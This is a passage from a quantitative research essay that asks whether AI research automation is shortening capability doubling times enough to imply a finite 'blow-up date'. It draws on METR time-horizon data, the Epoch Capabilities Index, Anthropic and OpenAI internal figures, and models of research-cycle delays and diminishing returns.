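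A doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same gain in ability at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares how long METR's tasks take people with how hard they are for AI systems, and finds that the relation changes shape for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. A series that passes through this range could appear to change pace even if the underlying progress was steady. Checking a second index does not necessarily reveal such errors. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a shared measurement artefact could explain why two indices both show an acceleration in 2024.

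Release timing can also create a false acceleration. If companies start to publish models more often, the best public score rises sooner even if their internal research continues at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by drawing a line between successive record-setting models instead of holding the score flat until the next release. It also compares eight curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, by how well they predict later data, so a flexible curve that only fits past noise scores lower.

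It is still much easier to find evidence of a speed-up than to estimate q. Tests on several of Epoch AI's measures favour acceleration, but different accelerating curves predict the data about equally well. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the time-horizon data, includes a curve with a finite blow-up date. Fitting that curve to the data hardly changed the prior distribution for the date.

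## What the record of AI progress shows so far

Both public measures with long enough records to compare show faster progress since 2024 than before. Doubling times may keep shrinking by a fixed ratio, as they would in a research loop with positive ε, in which case the remaining time R is finite. Or the trend may have stepped once from one constant pace to a faster one, in which case q has returned to 1 and there is no blow-up date. The two cases look alike until several doublings after the change.

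### METR's time horizon

Chan and colleagues read METR's data as showing that the time horizon doubled about every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. If 7 and 3 are treated as successive doubling times, the formula R = d1²/(d0 − d1) gives 2.25 months left after the 3-month doubling. Had that doubling started in January 2024, the time horizon would have reached infinity in June of that year. The formula fails here because each figure is an average over several doublings.

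The averages also depend on METR's choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives the resulting doubling times, with 95 per cent intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
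| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. These changes made the recent trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

To see what continuous shrinking would imply, we can use the rule R = T/(m − 1), where the growth rate rises by a factor of m over T months. The fits for 2024 onwards are centred on about the start of 2025. It is less clear where to centre the seven-month pace. The middle of the whole record is mid-2022, but mid-2021 is better if that pace mainly describes the models before 2024. The resulting blow-up dates are:

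| Centre of the older pace | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | May 2029 | November 2027 |
| Mid-2022 | February 2028 | January 2027 |

Counted from early December 2026, R ranges from six weeks to two and a half years if doubling times have been shrinking all along, and is infinite if the doubling time dropped once and then held steady. These figures are rough, but they can be checked against the current doubling time. The January 2027 date requires time horizons to be doubling about every five days now, which nobody has observed. The other three dates require them to be doubling every one to two months.

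METR's published record gives little support for shrinking doubling times. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that an exponential curve fit the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did. Estimates published since then don't show the doubling time shrinking steadily. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.6 months. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. If anything, the doubling time grew, but the intervals around the three estimates are wide enough that it could have shrunk.

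The statistical study *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier jump in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years probably comes from measuring progress by task length.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed to show a much shorter doubling time. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours instead of 5, which is a doubling every two months. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent interval for that horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes and the doubling time rose to nearly five months, so a handful of tasks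 can determine whether the latest doubling looks short or long. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite, so for most of the year the suite could not have shown doubling times shortening further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. We would expect exponential growth if the doubling time had shortened once and then stayed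 constant.

The average pace is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, including failed human attempts. The estimated horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent, because errors shared by all models cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had biased the times by giving harder tasks to stronger people. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at 4.3 months if growth is exponential, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Its author warns that the interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as known.

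A year earlier, doubling times in the same series had looked more like they were shrinking steadily. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's later fits, which use a few more models and a revised set of tasks, give doubling times for 2024 onwards that are shorter than both yearly figures, so they no longer support that steady sequence.

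### The AI 2027 curve

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe this series with shrinking doubling times. The version that titotal criticised makes each doubling time a fixed 10 per cent shorter than the last. The later AI Futures Model treats that ratio as uncertain.

Some readers thought the data had refuted the *AI 2027* curve within months. When METR published its results for GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter on the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the graph showed a four-hour horizon at the end of that year. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at the commenter's chosen success rate of 80 per cent. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 reached a little over an hour at that rate, still about two doublings short of four hours.

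That is evidence against the published graph, which was steeper than the model, but it has little bearing on the model's assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the model's curve reaches about 1 hour 55 minutes after a year. If doubling times did not shrink, it would reach 1 hour 35 minutes. METR's error bars are far wider than that 20-minute gap, so the first year of data could not have tested the assumption.

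AI research may be speeding up sooner than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This comparison and the one based on time horizons can both be right, because time horizon and research speed are different quantities.

### When the measure reaches infinity

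Ord points out that a time horizon can become infinite without general capability becoming infinite. METR's headline figure is the length of task at which a system succeeds 50 per cent of the time. A system that succeeds on 60 per cent of hour-long tasks and 55 per cent of year-long ones, and never falls below 51 per cent on longer ones, would have an infinite time horizon even though it would fail nearly half of the longest tasks.

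The approach to that point can look exactly like an intelligence explosion. For example, if ability rises by one unit a year and the time horizon equals 1/(10 − ability), the horizon doubles in a year as ability goes from 8 to 9. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that three, and the horizon becomes infinite when ability reaches 10. These doubling times form the halving series, even though ability rises at a constant rate throughout, including when it reaches 10. A blow-up date calculated from time horizons therefore applies to A only if someone has shown how the two are related.

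Ord sees a similar gap in the growth law. When A measures efficiency, the law describes a "labour explosion". Ord treats this as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

METR's task suites consist mostly of software problems that a program can score, and developers can train models on such problems directly. In the November update, according to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to work on is part of research, so the labour that AI systems supply could be growing more slowly than their time horizons.

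### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly with the logarithm of A, so a single step up in A's growth rate appears as one bend in the trend, while repeatedly shrinking doubling times appear as a line that keeps getting steeper. nostalgebraist described two bends in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. The first came in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the best score across all companies began to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI's models account for that bend. Anthropic's scores showed no bend then, but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025.

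Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, with a roughly straight trend before and after. If the loop had been shortening doubling times across the industry, the frontier should have sped up twice and now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, and that OpenAI had the same gain a year earlier.

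METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough investigation so far, reaches a different conclusion about the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

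The rule R = T/(m − 1) again shows what is at stake. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 15.5 months apart, so if doublings shrank throughout, the dates are:

| Acceleration factor | Blow-up date | Months left from early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (upper bound) | January 2027 | 1 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | September 2027 | 10 |
| 1.5 (lower bound) | November 2028 | 23 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | July 2029 | 31 |
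| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 2039 | 147 |

If the pace increased only once, R is infinite in every row. The choice between the readings therefore changes R more than all of METR's statistical uncertainty does.

These dates also depend on growth in computing power, which contributes to the scores. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if software alone doubled the overall pace, software progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The same rule gives February 2027 at 2.5 times and the second week of December 2026 at 3 times, which shows how unreliable this sort of extrapolation is. Cotra calls the version that leads to superintelligence within a year "naive".

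The year of data since October 2025 offers a partial test of whether doubling times are shrinking continuously or fell in a step. With a factor of 1.9, continuous shrinking would have made progress about twice as fast in October 2026 as in October 2025, while a step would have left the pace unchanged over those twelve months. To nostalgebraist, the public scores look roughly straight after the bend, but they are few and noisy. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a third description also fits well: a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump from a larger model would be due more to spending than to the loop. METR rejects a jump alone, but a jump together with a steeper slope is harder to rule out.

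### Training efficiency

Training efficiency is the closest of the three to A, but it has the poorest data. The usual figure, a doubling every 4.5 months from software improvements alone, is a single average over several years, so it supplies a d0 for the formula but no d1. The series therefore doesn't favour either the 19 months of the worked example or a single step to a faster pace, after which the doublings would continue indefinitely.

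Even the average doubling time is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for the contribution of better algorithms implies that it is between 2.7 and 13.5 months. The feedback in the worked example would shorten a doubling from 4.5 months to 3.4, a change too small to detect when the estimate is that uncertain.

Running costs are a more direct guide to how many automated researchers a company can afford. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, the price halves every 3.8 months and every 1.2 months respectively, but part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware.

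Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If a model reached its score with less compute than outsiders assumed, its training was more efficient than they calculated, and recent doublings of efficiency could have taken less than 4.5 months. Checking whether doubling times are still shrinking would require corrected compute figures and dates for a series of models, and only the companies have those figures.

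### Measurements inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. Chan and colleagues cite two sets from Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September it reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 per cent in March.

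The second series doubled almost every month, but a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so fewer than two doublings remain whatever happens to A. The share is also hard to convert into an amount of labour. If people still did the other 74 per cent of the work at their old speed, each person's output would be at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times what it was. But according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, presumably because AI also speeds up the work that people still direct closely.

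OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts agent time instead. By mid-August, the company's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues note that this measures activity rather than effective research labour, since an agent's day may be worth much more or much less than a person's. OpenAI acknowledges that growing compute confounds the trend and that people still steer the work and delay parts of it.

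Self-reports have known problems. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better method. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or to Fable 5, a model released about four months later, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Repeating the experiment with each new model would track labour gains over time without relying on anyone's impressions. So far it is a pilot on one task, of a kind well suited to AI systems.

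Cotra's calculation links these labour figures to the pace of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour gain has to be the square of the gain in pace, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, which brings it close to the staff's figure of 12. But with the two-thirds weight on computing that Ho and Whitfill use, the labour gain would have to be the cube of the gain in pace, or between 8-fold and 27-fold before that adjustment. The agreement with the self-reports is encouraging, but it depends on a weight that nobody has measured.

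### Whether the loop caused the speed-up

The 2024 speedup almost certainly had causes other than AI doing AI research. Coding agents were too weak then to do much research, and reasoning models had just arrived. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January revision, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 because spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing so fast. It started from a small base, so it could grow much faster than total spending, but it can't do so for long once it makes up a sizeable part of the total.

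Anthropic's acceleration is harder to explain away. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although it thinks other factors influenced the start in late 2025. METR had seen the company's compute and headcount data, which an outsider would want in order to test nostalgebraist's explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's position has been close to METR's. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

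AI assistance probably now speeds up progress in at least one company, but that doesn't mean doubling times will keep shrinking. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence that progress will accelerate afterwards on fixed hardware. The twofold speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments stops extra labour from helping at all, though the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson adds that anyone who attributes the speed-up to new training methods instead of AI labour should conclude that research effort yields more progress than expected, which also strengthens the loop.

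There is good evidence that recent doublings are shorter than those before 2024. The formula needs a first doubling that the loop shortened, with each later doubling shorter by the same ratio, and nobody has established that one has occurred. Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is the best candidate. If its pace has been rising continuously by METR's central estimate, its scores should climb about twice as fast between October 2026 and April 2027 as in the year before. At METR's lower bound, they would climb 1.4 times as fast. If the pace instead rose in a single step, they would keep climbing at the same rate. Half a year of scores might be enough to detect a doubling of the pace, but probably not a rise of 40 per cent, since METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 even with a full year of data.

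## Correcting for the time each research cycle takes

The formulas for the remaining time assume that every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, because the growth law makes the rate of progress depend on the current value of A. But a better training method doesn't speed up an AI company's research until the company has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work, so the pace of research depends on an earlier value of A. This delay has little effect while A takes years to double, but a large one once the doubling time falls below the delay, as it eventually must in the geometric series.

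Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone each time, so the volume rises in steps. Steps that short rarely matter, but a step in AI research can last months or years.

### Generation time and doubling time

The generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, differs from the doubling time, as an example of Ord's shows. Suppose one loop doubles its input every second and another quadruples it every two seconds. Both average one doubling per second, so their doubling times are equal, but their generation times are one second and two seconds. In general,

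doubling time = generation time / doublings per cycle

The doubling time can fall because cycles get shorter or because each cycle achieves more, but only shorter cycles can produce a finite blow-up date.

To see why, take the growth law dA/dt = A², with time in months and A starting at 1. This curve reaches infinity after exactly one month. Now suppose that the gains arrive only at the end of each month, so that each month adds A² to A:

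| Month | A at the end | Doublings during the month | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 30 days |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 19 days |
| 3 | 42 | 2.8 | 11 days |
| 4 | 1,806 | 5.4 | 5.6 days |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 10.8 | 2.8 days |
| 6 | 11 trillion | 21.6 | 1.4 days |

From the fourth month on, the doubling time halves every month, so the number of doublings per month doubles. Each batch of doublings therefore still takes a month, and A is finite at the end of every month.

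### What a finite date requires

Ord's theorem (August 2026) applies to any loop that improves A in separate cycles. The argument has three steps:

1. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A. For A to pass every finite level before some date, the loop must therefore run infinitely many times before that date.
2. Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite total. A constant generation time rules this out, and so does any minimum length, however small. Cycles that shrink as 1/n also fail, because their total grows without limit.
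3. The gains must add up without limit, or A levels off. This is a weak requirement. Adding 1 in every cycle is enough, and so is adding only 1/n in the nth.

A finite blow-up date requires the cycles to have both a finite total length and an unlimited total gain. An excess of one can't make up for a lack of the other, as two extreme cases from Ord show. In one, the nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is extremely fast, but there is no blow-up date. In the other, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A. This curve blows up after about 101 months if the first cycle takes a month. Six weeks before that date, A has risen by only about 420 units.

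Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects gains from repeatedly redesigning it to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

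If research cycles have a minimum length, the acceleration is temporary. As AI takes over the work, cycles shorten from human speed towards machine speed, and doubling times shrink with them. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, A grows exponentially again, at a much faster rate than before, provided that each cycle still improves it by the same percentage. A curve that reaches infinity on a finite date might fit the middle phase well, even though A never reaches infinity.

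### Shortened doublings without a finite date

Suppose A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on. Ord points out that this growth is faster than exponential but has no blow-up date. If the growth rate rises smoothly at that pace, A after t months is e^(0.05t²) times its starting value, which is finite for every t. The table gives the doubling times and the remaining time that an observer would calculate from each successive pair, using R = d1²/(d0 − d1).

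| Doubling | Length in months | Calculated months left |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.7 | |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3rd | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 4th | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 5th | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 10th | 0.6 | 10.5 |

Every doubling is shorter than the last, and the formula always returns a finite answer. That answer keeps growing because the ratio between successive doubling times rises towards 1, from 0.41 for the first pair to 0.95 for the last. An observer with exact data would notice this after a few doublings, but in real measurements the rise would be hard to distinguish from noise.

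Even exact data would not be enough to predict what happens later, because a loop can have a constant ratio for twenty doublings and then reach its minimum generation time. Ord accepts that a growth rate that rises with A is some evidence for a finite date, but also wants to know how that relationship is changing, and how quickly and how far companies can cut the generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score.

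### A fixed delay in the growth law

Li and colleagues put the delay into the growth law itself. They assume that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed time D, while ideas get harder to find as soon as A rises:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t − D))^λ

If D is above zero, A never reaches infinity in finite time, whatever the value of r. The proof divides time into stretches of length D. The AI workforce during each stretch depends only on A's value in the previous stretch, so it is fixed and finite. A finite workforce can't raise A to infinity, because ideas get harder to find as A rises. A is therefore finite at the end of the stretch, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. Li and colleagues also prove that A doesn't reach infinity in finite time when improvements arrive at random times.

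If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If A took 6.4 months to grow from a thousand to a million, it would reach a trillion 6.4 months later. The doubling time of A halves about every 6.4 months, so it shrinks towards zero, but A remains finite at every date.

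This long-run pace depends only on r and D, while ε, which sets the pace without a delay, matters only in the early years.

The proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements help immediately through a second channel. A better prompt can help within minutes, but by Ord's theorem even a one-minute minimum delay rules out A becoming infinite at a finite date. A delay that short would have no practical effect until A had grown enormously.

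Burtsev reaches the same limit by asking how quickly a small extra gain multiplies. Suppose a lucky discovery puts log A slightly ahead of its expected path. If r is above 1, that lead grows from cycle to cycle. Without a delay, it grows at ε times the current growth rate of A, which rises without limit as progress speeds up. With a delay D, its growth rate always stays below

ln r / D

(Burtsev uses a more general "reproduction number" instead of r, but the two are equal in the growth law.) More researchers or chips can bring the loop closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher r can raise it.

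With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a three-month delay, the limit is 10.9 per cent a month. The table applies Burtsev's equation to these values:

| Pace of progress | Monthly growth of a small lead, no delay | Monthly growth of a small lead, 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling of A per 4.5 months | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Ten times that pace | 60% | 9.0% |
| No limit on the pace | no limit | approaches 10.9% |

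The delay removes more than a third of the feedback at the starting pace and most of it once progress is ten times as fast. Burtsev's own scenarios use a half-year delay, which would halve the limit.

### How short the cycles could become

The estimates above assume a three-month delay because a large training run takes roughly that long. Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives that figure for leading systems in early 2025, and puts the time between new generations at one to two years. Releases have since become more frequent, with two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But companies can improve a model without training a new one from scratch, so release dates are a poor guide to the time between generations.

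A company could also shorten its training runs on purpose. If a new method is twice as efficient, the company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable model in half the time. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company with a two-month run gains a factor of 30 in efficiency. It could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. They add that fast progress would push companies towards shorter runs, since a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished.

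Forethought's central estimate is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, which corresponds to ε = 0.2. To halve the length of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the length of the training run, which takes one more doubling of software. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings, which lowers ε to about 0.17 and makes the acceleration take about 20 per cent longer.

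The same reasoning turns any ε into ε/(1 + ε), so retraining slows strong feedback more than weak feedback. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the totals are:

| ε without retraining | ε with retraining | Months for all doublings, without | Months for all doublings, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 35 | 41 |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 19 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 |

In this model, training runs halve in length each time progress doubles in speed, so the cycle lengths form a geometric series. This meets Ord's condition, and the model keeps its finite date. Li and colleagues hold the retraining delay fixed, so their model has no finite date. Whether retraining removes the finite date therefore depends on how far training runs can shrink.

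Eth and Davidson argue that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as each run can be somewhat faster than the last. Ord's theorem shows that this condition is too weak. If runs take 2 months, 1½ months, 1⅓ months and so on, approaching one month, each is faster than the last, but their total length grows without limit. The same can happen if runs shrink towards zero too slowly. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that shortening every run might prevent a company from keeping up its returns to research. Ord expects training runs to reach a fixed minimum length.

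But a minimum run length might not matter for a long time. Suppose runs could shrink from three months to one week. If their length halved with every six doublings of software, they would reach that minimum after A had grown about five-million-fold. Until then, the curve with a finite date would describe progress well. With the stronger feedback of ε = 0.39, run length halves with every 3.6 doublings, and runs would reach the minimum after A had grown about 9,000-fold.

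Retraining causes a much longer delay if full automation happens suddenly. Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which AI suddenly takes over all the research and software at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to training. The table gives the number of months until software reaches infinity.

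| Doublings of software before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the earlier estimate. The results differ because the spreadsheet starts with training runs that are still long even though research is already ten times as fast, while the earlier estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their runs all along.

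The spreadsheet still reaches infinity because it treats retraining as continuous. It assumes that computing power the company spends on training today makes the working AI systems slightly better today, so part of the feedback has no delay. If researchers had to wait for each training run to finish before using the new model, progress would reach infinity by a finite date only if the runs kept getting shorter fast enough. The 16 months in the middle row are therefore better read as the time until progress becomes extremely fast than as evidence that a loop with retraining can have a blow-up date.

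Training is also only one part of the cycle. Burtsev's delay covers the whole time between an improvement in capability and the faster research it produces, including evaluation and deployment. Faster training would not shorten a safety test that has to run for a fixed number of weeks.

### Time to tenfold speed

The delayed and undelayed models differ completely on the blow-up date, but much less over the next year or two. The table compares them with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A doubles steadily every 4.5 months before the loop starts, and its growth then changes smoothly from that pace. The figures for delayed feedback come from a numerical solution of Li and colleagues' equation.

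| Months until | No feedback | 3-month delay | 1-month delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has grown 10 times | 15 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| A has grown 1,000 times | 45 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| A has grown 1,000,000 times | 90 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| Progress is 10 times as fast | never | 36 | 22 | 15 |
| A is infinite | never | never | never | 17 |

For a tenfold gain in A, a three-month delay adds about a month and a half to the wait. For a thousandfold gain, it adds eight months, but the feedback still makes the wait about half as long as it would be at a constant pace. The delay therefore weakens the case for a very short forecast, but progress stays well ahead of the old trend.

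The time needed to reach tenfold speed is much more sensitive to delay. Each month of delay adds about seven months, so a three-month delay more than doubles the wait, from 15 months to 36. Chan and colleagues estimated 17 months by adding up separate doublings with no delay. A delay as long as today's training runs would make that estimate far too low.

The reason is that the AI systems doing the research fall further behind the best available software as progress speeds up. A three-month delay puts them two thirds of a doubling behind at the starting pace, and about six doublings behind when progress is ten times as fast. Each of those doublings makes the remaining problems harder, but the systems working on them don't yet have the ability it adds. A must therefore grow more than a hundred-million-fold before progress is ten times as fast, compared with about 370-fold without a delay. Software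 might well reach a ceiling before then, in which case progress would never become that fast.

An observer inside the delayed loop could easily mistake it for one that blows up at a finite date. During the second year after the loop starts, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. The rule R = T/(m − 1) would then put the blow-up date 11 months away. On that date A is still finite, but it doubles about every two weeks, so the observer would be right to expect something drastic by then.

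A more extreme example is the curve with monthly growth of 10, 20, 30 per cent and so on, which has no blow-up date but on which A grows more than three-trillion-fold in two years. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if growth never changed its shape. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring what human researchers alone would have achieved in a decade.

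## Correcting for limits and for gradual automation

The doubling ratio q stays constant only while r, the returns to research effort, stays constant, and r can't stay constant forever. Davidson and Houlden point out that no software could make a basic calculator perform like a top human expert, so any stock of chips must have some best possible software. Research can't raise A past that limit, so r has to fall below 1 before A reaches it. Once r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

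### Doublings that shorten, then lengthen

Suppose q starts at 0.76, as in the worked example whose first doubling takes 4.5 months, but rises by 0.04 with each doubling. The last column gives the remaining time that an observer would calculate from the two latest doublings, using R = d1²/(d0 − d1).

| Doubling | q | Length in months | Months since the start | Months since the start if q stays at 0.76 | Calculated months left |
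|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| 2nd | 0.76 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| 3rd | 0.80 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 0.84 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| 5th | 0.88 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| 6th | 0.92 | 1.9 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 21.4 |
| 7th | 0.96 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 42.9 |
| 8th | 1.00 | 1.8 | 20.4 | 16.7 | never ends |
| 9th | 1.04 | 1.9 | 22.3 | 17.2 | never ends |
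| 10th | 1.08 | 2.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | never ends |

With q fixed at 0.76, A becomes infinite after 18.75 months. At that point, the other curve has just completed its seventh doubling and is progressing at its maximum rate, 2.5 times the initial rate. A thousandfold gain takes 24.3 months on that curve, compared with 17.5 months with q fixed and 45 months if every doubling lasted 4.5 months. The times to the first eightfold gain differ by only four days between the two curves.

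Because returns are falling, the calculated time left in the last column stays at about 11 months and then climbs. If q had stayed constant, it would have dropped from 10.8 months to 8.2 between the second doubling and the third. Detecting this difference in real data would take very precise measurements, because the change in q from 0.76 to 0.80 makes the third doubling only four days longer.

The height of a limit can matter less than how early it starts to reduce returns. Ord notes that exponential growth turns into an S-curve if the equation contains an extra term that is negligible at first and dominates later. Hyperbolic growth can have such a term too. One comes from multiplying the growth rate by 1 − A/K, where K is the limit. If ε is 0.39 and K is a million times the starting value of A, the limit delays a thousandfold gain by less than an hour and A's arrival at half the limit by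 about a day and a half. Ord expects hyperbolic growth to stop fitting the data sooner than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level of A. With a limit like this one, the blow-up date is still a good estimate of when A gets close to its maximum, but it is far too early if returns decline from the first doubling onwards, as in the table.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

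Davidson and Houlden assume the early kind of decline. Their simulation begins at full automation, holds computing power fixed, and repeats two steps after each doubling of software:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − r0/N

Here p is the exponent on research labour, r0 is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings between the start and the limit. If r didn't change, the first line would be q = 2^(−ε) again, because ε = p − β and β = p/r. The rule also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates from the same companies.

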